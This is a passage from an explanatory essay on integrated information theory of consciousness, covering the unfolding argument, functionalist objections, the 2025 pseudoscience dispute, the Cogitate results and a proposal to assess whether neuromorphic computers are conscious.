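Adrien Doerig and colleagues set out the best-known version, the unfolding argument, in 2019. For any network with feedback, in which signals loop back to earlier parts, it is mathematically possible to build a second network that has no feedback and gives the same outputs for the same inputs. One way is to make a copy of the parts for each moment in time, so that signals only move forward. According to IIT, the first network may be conscious but the second can't be, even though both would give the same answers, including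 "I'm awake" and "I see a red square". Researchers can't observe another system's experience and have to rely on such reports, so no experiment of this kind could reveal a difference between the two.

*Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (Hanson and Walker, 2020) illustrates the argument with two tollbooth circuits that do the same job as the coin counters Albantakis and colleagues later analysed. Each circuit lifts a barrier after eight coins. It has three memory units, just enough for eight states, and represents each count with a three-digit code. In the first circuit, Hanson and Walker assigned the codes at random, except for 000, which they gave to the state that lifts the barrier. The wiring needed to step through these codes happened to include feedback, and Φ was above zero in every state.

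For the second circuit they chose the codes 000, 100, 010, 110, 001, 101, 011 and 111, which count up in binary with the digits reversed. The first digit flips with every coin, the second flips if the first was 1, and the third flips if the first two were both 1. Each unit therefore depends only on itself and the units before it, and without feedback from later units to earlier ones, Φ was zero in every state.

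The circuits' equal size matters because unfolding usually produces a much larger network, and a defender of IIT could argue that the difference in size is relevant.

Hanson and Walker say that a theory of consciousness fails when its prediction conflicts with what researchers infer from their observations. If researchers go by what the tollbooths do, they have to judge both alike. IIT judges them differently, so it must be wrong about one of them, and nobody needs to run an experiment to show this. If researchers go by the codes and the wiring instead, they are using the same information that IIT uses to make its prediction, so the inference and the prediction can never conflict, and nothing could count against IIT. Hanson and Walker think IIT's supporters switch between these standards, trusting people's reports in the laboratory but dismissing the reports of lookalikes that IIT deems unconscious.

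The argument may rule out too many theories. In 2020, Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel, a former student of Tononi's, generalized it to any theory whose prediction could change when one system is swapped for another that gives the same reports. Ganesh (2020) wrote in *C-Wars* that, under certain assumptions, their version implied that every existing theory of consciousness was already falsified before anyone ran an experiment. Ganesh replied that many functionalist theories avoid this result.

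### Being and doing

Findlay's colleagues accept the first half of the unfolding argument. In *What we are is more than what we do*, Albantakis and Tononi (2021) agree that a system without feedback could in principle perform any computation, and perhaps even reproduce complex human behaviour. They deny that this is evidence of experience, because they think consciousness depends on what a system is, not what it does. Their example is a blank screen with a single dot. A camera and a person can both find the dot and stay fixed on it, but the person also sees an expanse of space around it, with countless places that adjoin, overlap or contain one another. The camera's success does not suggest that it sees this space.

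Critics also say that IIT is untestable. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, answers that healthy adults can check their reports against their own experience. An unfolded copy would produce the same words without experiencing anything, so its reports shouldn't count as evidence. On this view, scientists should test a theory on people before applying it to other systems. Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023), in *When philosophical nuance matters*, likewise propose restricting the systems on which researchers build a science of consciousness, without changing its methods. Ellia, Hendren and colleagues (2021), in *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity*, argue that a deeper error is to assume that science can and should explain only objective properties.

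Each side relies on something the other rejects. The critics assume that systems with the same outputs provide the same evidence of experience, but this rule would be odd elsewhere. A clockwork watch and a quartz watch can show the same time, and nobody thinks this makes claims about quartz untestable. The comparison gives IIT only limited support, though, because nobody can find experience by opening a head the way they can find a crystal by opening a watch.

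Albantakis assumes that what explains consciousness in people also explains it in circuits very unlike them. People can tell from their own experience that they are conscious, but not that feedback is the reason. Everyone available for testing has a brain full of feedback, and nobody has an unfolded brain, without feedback, for comparison. Doerig and two colleagues argued in 2022 that first-person experience cannot rescue theories like IIT.

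### The functionalist answer

A functionalist can accept every figure in the 2024 paper and still reject its conclusion. Findlay and his co-authors worked out what IIT implies about a computer, so their conclusion holds only if IIT is correct. Albantakis seems to see the dispute the same way, writing that more sophisticated machines won't resolve it and that it depends on how well each approach explains human consciousness.

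The calculation did at least make IIT's position clearer. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) mentions that the philosopher David Chalmers had publicly asked why, according to IIT, a standard von Neumann computer could not be conscious. The analysis of the 117-unit computer answers that question with a worked example.

In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) cite that answer as a sharp new version of the old objection that a simulated brain is no more conscious than simulated water is wet. They concede that matching a brain's inputs and outputs is not enough, because a giant lookup table could do that. They also concede that a conscious machine would need the right internal organization, and that this would have to come from how its own parts affect one another, regardless of how an observer labels them.

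They would test for the right organization by forcing one part of a system into a certain state and recording what happens in the other parts and at the output. Two systems share an organization if every such intervention on one has a counterpart in the other, with matching results.

They illustrate this with two on–off variables, x and y. At each step, x takes y's old value, and y switches on if either the old x or the input was on, but not both. A machine that stores x and y in two registers and overwrites them at each step passes the test. An unfolded version has a separate y for every moment, so an experimenter would have to interfere with many parts instead of one to hold y off. The two machines differ in organization although their outputs match, and a functionalist of this kind can say that only the first has what consciousness requires.

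Findlay's computer is harder to dismiss on these grounds because it isn't unfolded. It stores the state of each of the target's units in a lasting register. If someone switched off P′ at the start of an eight-update cycle, the computer should move to whatever state the target would reach with P off, so it might well pass much of the test. Kanai and Ma don't assess Findlay's computer, and they leave the status of stored-program computers open.

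Their main theorem says that if consciousness depends on this sort of organization, and a machine has the same organization as a conscious brain, then the machine has the same conscious properties. They acknowledge that the proof follows almost immediately from the definitions. They want to shift the burden of proof, so that anyone who denies that a simulated brain is conscious has to identify the structure it lacks.

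Findlay's group would point to the brain's integrated cause–effect structure. Kanai and Ma object to how integrated information theory (IIT) looks for this structure. They think treating hardware elements as the units is already an outside observer's choice, since a computer's natural units might be combinations of those elements. They also doubt IIT's exclusion rule, which allows a system to be conscious at only one scale. Without that rule, a simulation could have an experience at its own coarse scale, whatever was happening in the underlying circuits.

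The first objection is a little unfair to the group, which did look for larger units in its computer, though only ones that met IIT's requirements. The second is more serious, because without exclusion the 2024 conclusion could fail even if much of the rest of IIT were right. But Kanai and Ma have no replacement for exclusion. A system may have several organizations at different scales, and they admit they can't yet say which one matters for consciousness.

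### The dispute in *Nature Neuroscience*

The argument over testability became a public dispute in September 2023, when 124 researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. *Nature Neuroscience* published a fuller version of the accusation in 2025, along with a reply that Findlay co-signed.

Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?*, argue that IIT's core claims are untestable even in principle. The theory's supporters call its axioms about experience irrefutable but have revised them, and the axioms alone do not yield a formula for Φ. To calculate Φ for a brain, researchers would have to consider every component at every scale, from quantum events to whole brain regions and from nanoseconds to days. IIT also attributes consciousness to small grids of logic gates, even inactive ones. The critics write that if this consciousness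 has no observable consequences, claiming that the grids have it is no different from claiming that they have souls.

"In principle" seems too strong for the problem of calculation, since the obstacle is the brain's size. Still, nobody can directly check IIT's central claim, that Φ is the quantity of consciousness, without computing Φ for a brain. A faster computer would not help with the separate problem of the grids.

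Findlay was one of 22 signatories of the reply, *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?* (Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues, 2025). They maintain that IIT explains the presence and quality of consciousness in objective, testable terms, and that it has decades of conceptual, mathematical and empirical work behind it. They interpret the attack as a sign of crisis in computational functionalism, which they call the dominant paradigm. The New York Times (2025) quoted their remark that the 2023 letter "had much fervor and little fact". Hoel, whose own generalization of the unfolding argument had posed problems for IIT, also signed the reply.

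Diagnosing a crisis doesn't really answer the charge. Many of the critics are probably functionalists, but a functionalist can be right that a rival theory is untestable. In the same volume, Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) critically assessed the accusation and looked for lessons the field could draw from the clash. Their title, *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*, suggests that they wanted to get past both sides' labels.

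### What the brain evidence supports

The group's best-known evidence is the brain-stimulation test described earlier, the perturbational complexity index. Marshall and colleagues call it the most accurate clinical marker of consciousness. They stress that IIT predicted, before the test confirmed it, that consciousness requires a brain whose parts work together and can enter many different states. They explain the loss of consciousness in some seizures the same way. Neurons across large regions fire in step, so the brain is active and tightly connected but has few states available.

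Klincewicz and colleagues agree that the brain-stimulation research is good science, but deny that it supports IIT. The index doesn't measure Φ, and they expect that almost any sensible measure of complexity would be higher in conscious people. Other theories also predict simpler brain activity in deep sleep and under anaesthesia. A person who is awake also differs from one who is asleep or in a coma in many ways other than consciousness. The same problem arises with brain-injured patients. *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand* compares these patients' index scores with a diagnosis based on behaviour, and takes the results to show a tight association between consciousness and purposeful behaviour, which a functionalist would also expect.

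The last objection is somewhat weaker against IIT's account of deep sleep. In the dream study that Mayner described, everyone was in non-REM sleep, so the difference between sleeping and waking could not explain the result. But this doesn't distinguish IIT from other theories that require lasting or widespread brain activity. Predicting the result first deserves some credit, though less than if rival theories had predicted the opposite.

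A more distinctive prediction of IIT is that disabling an already silent neuron should change the experience, even though the neuron's activity stays the same. This is because, in IIT, experience depends on what a unit could do as well as what it is doing. Many theories based only on activity would predict no change. Albantakis wrote in 2025 that an experiment was under way to test whether silent neurons contribute to experience.

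The largest direct test so far gave IIT a mixed result. In the Cogitate study, supporters of IIT and of global neuronal workspace theory agreed in advance on what each theory predicted. The workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when regions at the front of the brain broadcast it widely. According to The New York Times, eight laboratories scanned 267 volunteers as they looked at images and played video games. The researchers used functional MRI, magnetic recordings and, in some epilepsy patients, electrodes inside the brain. The results, published in *Nature* in April 2025, supported some of each theory's predictions and contradicted others. IIT's main failed prediction was that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronized for as long as people saw an image.

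Liad Mudrik, who co-led the study, cites such a failure as proof that IIT is testable, saying in Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science* that her team even "managed to falsify" one prediction. Joel Snyder, one of the critics, replied that other theories could have produced the same predictions. Both may be right. Albantakis describes a common distinction between "weak" IIT, the search for signs of integration in the brain, and "strong" IIT, the claim that every experience is identical to a cause–effect structure. Cogitate tested claims closer to weak IIT. The argument about computers depends on strong IIT, which the study barely tested. If a failed prediction about the cortex doesn't weaken strong IIT, a successful one can't support it much either.

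### A plan for brain-like computers

In their November 2025 essay, Marshall, Findlay, Albantakis and Tononi proposed extending the 2024 analysis to other kinds of machine. The essay was one of three equal winners of a $100,000 prize from the Institute of Noetic Sciences (IONS). According to IONS's *Linda G. O'Bryant Noetic Sciences Research Prize*, judges chose the winners from eight finalists and 56 proposals. The award does little to settle the scientific dispute, because the organizers excluded proposals that treat consciousness as an illusion and asked for ideas involving "non-local" consciousness that extends beyond ordinary space and time.

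The researchers first need a way to estimate φs, the measure of how integrated a system is, for larger systems. They can get a computer's table of state transitions from its design, but finding the cut that disrupts the system least is hard. Even if they considered only divisions into two parts, they would have more than half a million to check for 20 units and about 8 × 10³⁴ for 117 units.

Marshall and colleagues suggest two shortcuts for estimating φs: examining only the most promising states and cuts, chosen by the pattern of connections, or taking random samples and reporting a range of likely values. They would try both on small networks whose exact φs they can calculate, see how the errors grow with size, and project those errors onto larger systems. Researchers already have several rough substitutes for integrated information, but Marshall and colleagues think nobody has checked them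 against φs well enough to use them in testing the theory.

Sampling the cuts is risky because missing a single one can change the result. One cut that loses nothing is enough to make φs zero, so if the sample misses that cut, a machine that is really a collection of separate parts will look like a unified whole.

The first machine on their list is a model of a neuromorphic, or brain-like, computer, whose parts work in parallel, communicate when something happens, and adapt locally. It lacks the bottlenecks of the 2024 computer, so it is more likely to form a large complex, but it is harder to analyse. The researchers would program it to simulate a small target network, then compare the cause–effect structures of the computer and the network. They suggest BrainScaleS, an existing neuromorphic platform, as a practical way to run such simulations.

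They expect one of three results. The machine might have little or no cause–effect structure, like the conventional computer. It might have a rich structure resembling that of the system it simulates, in which case function and experience would go together on that hardware. Or it might have a rich structure unrelated to what it simulates. According to IIT, this third machine would be conscious, but its experience would have nothing to do with its task, so if it simulated a cheerful person, its cheerful remarks would not indicate how it felt.

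To tell these results apart, the researchers need to measure how similar two structures are, regardless of how the units are named. They propose trying every way of matching the units and keeping the closest fit. Four units allow 24 matchings, but ten allow more than 3.6 million, so this step would need shortcuts too. The group has already done some of the preparatory work. In 2026, it published its method for finding a system's larger units.

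Marshall and colleagues think that misjudging whether machines are conscious would be morally harmful. Denying consciousness to machines that have it would create "a new class of sentient slaves", and attributing it to machines that lack it could divert limited resources to things that feel nothing. They add that what a machine feels also matters, because our obligations to a system capable of pain would differ from those to one that was merely aware. They consider IIT well suited to these questions because it aims to explain what an experience is like as well as whether there is one.

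Klincewicz and colleagues worry that IIT could influence decisions about abortion, unresponsive patients, insects, lab-grown brain tissue and AI before there is good evidence for it. The group's plan would not resolve this worry by itself. Better estimates of φs would let engineers identify which machines are conscious according to IIT, but evidence for the theory would still have to come from experiments on people.
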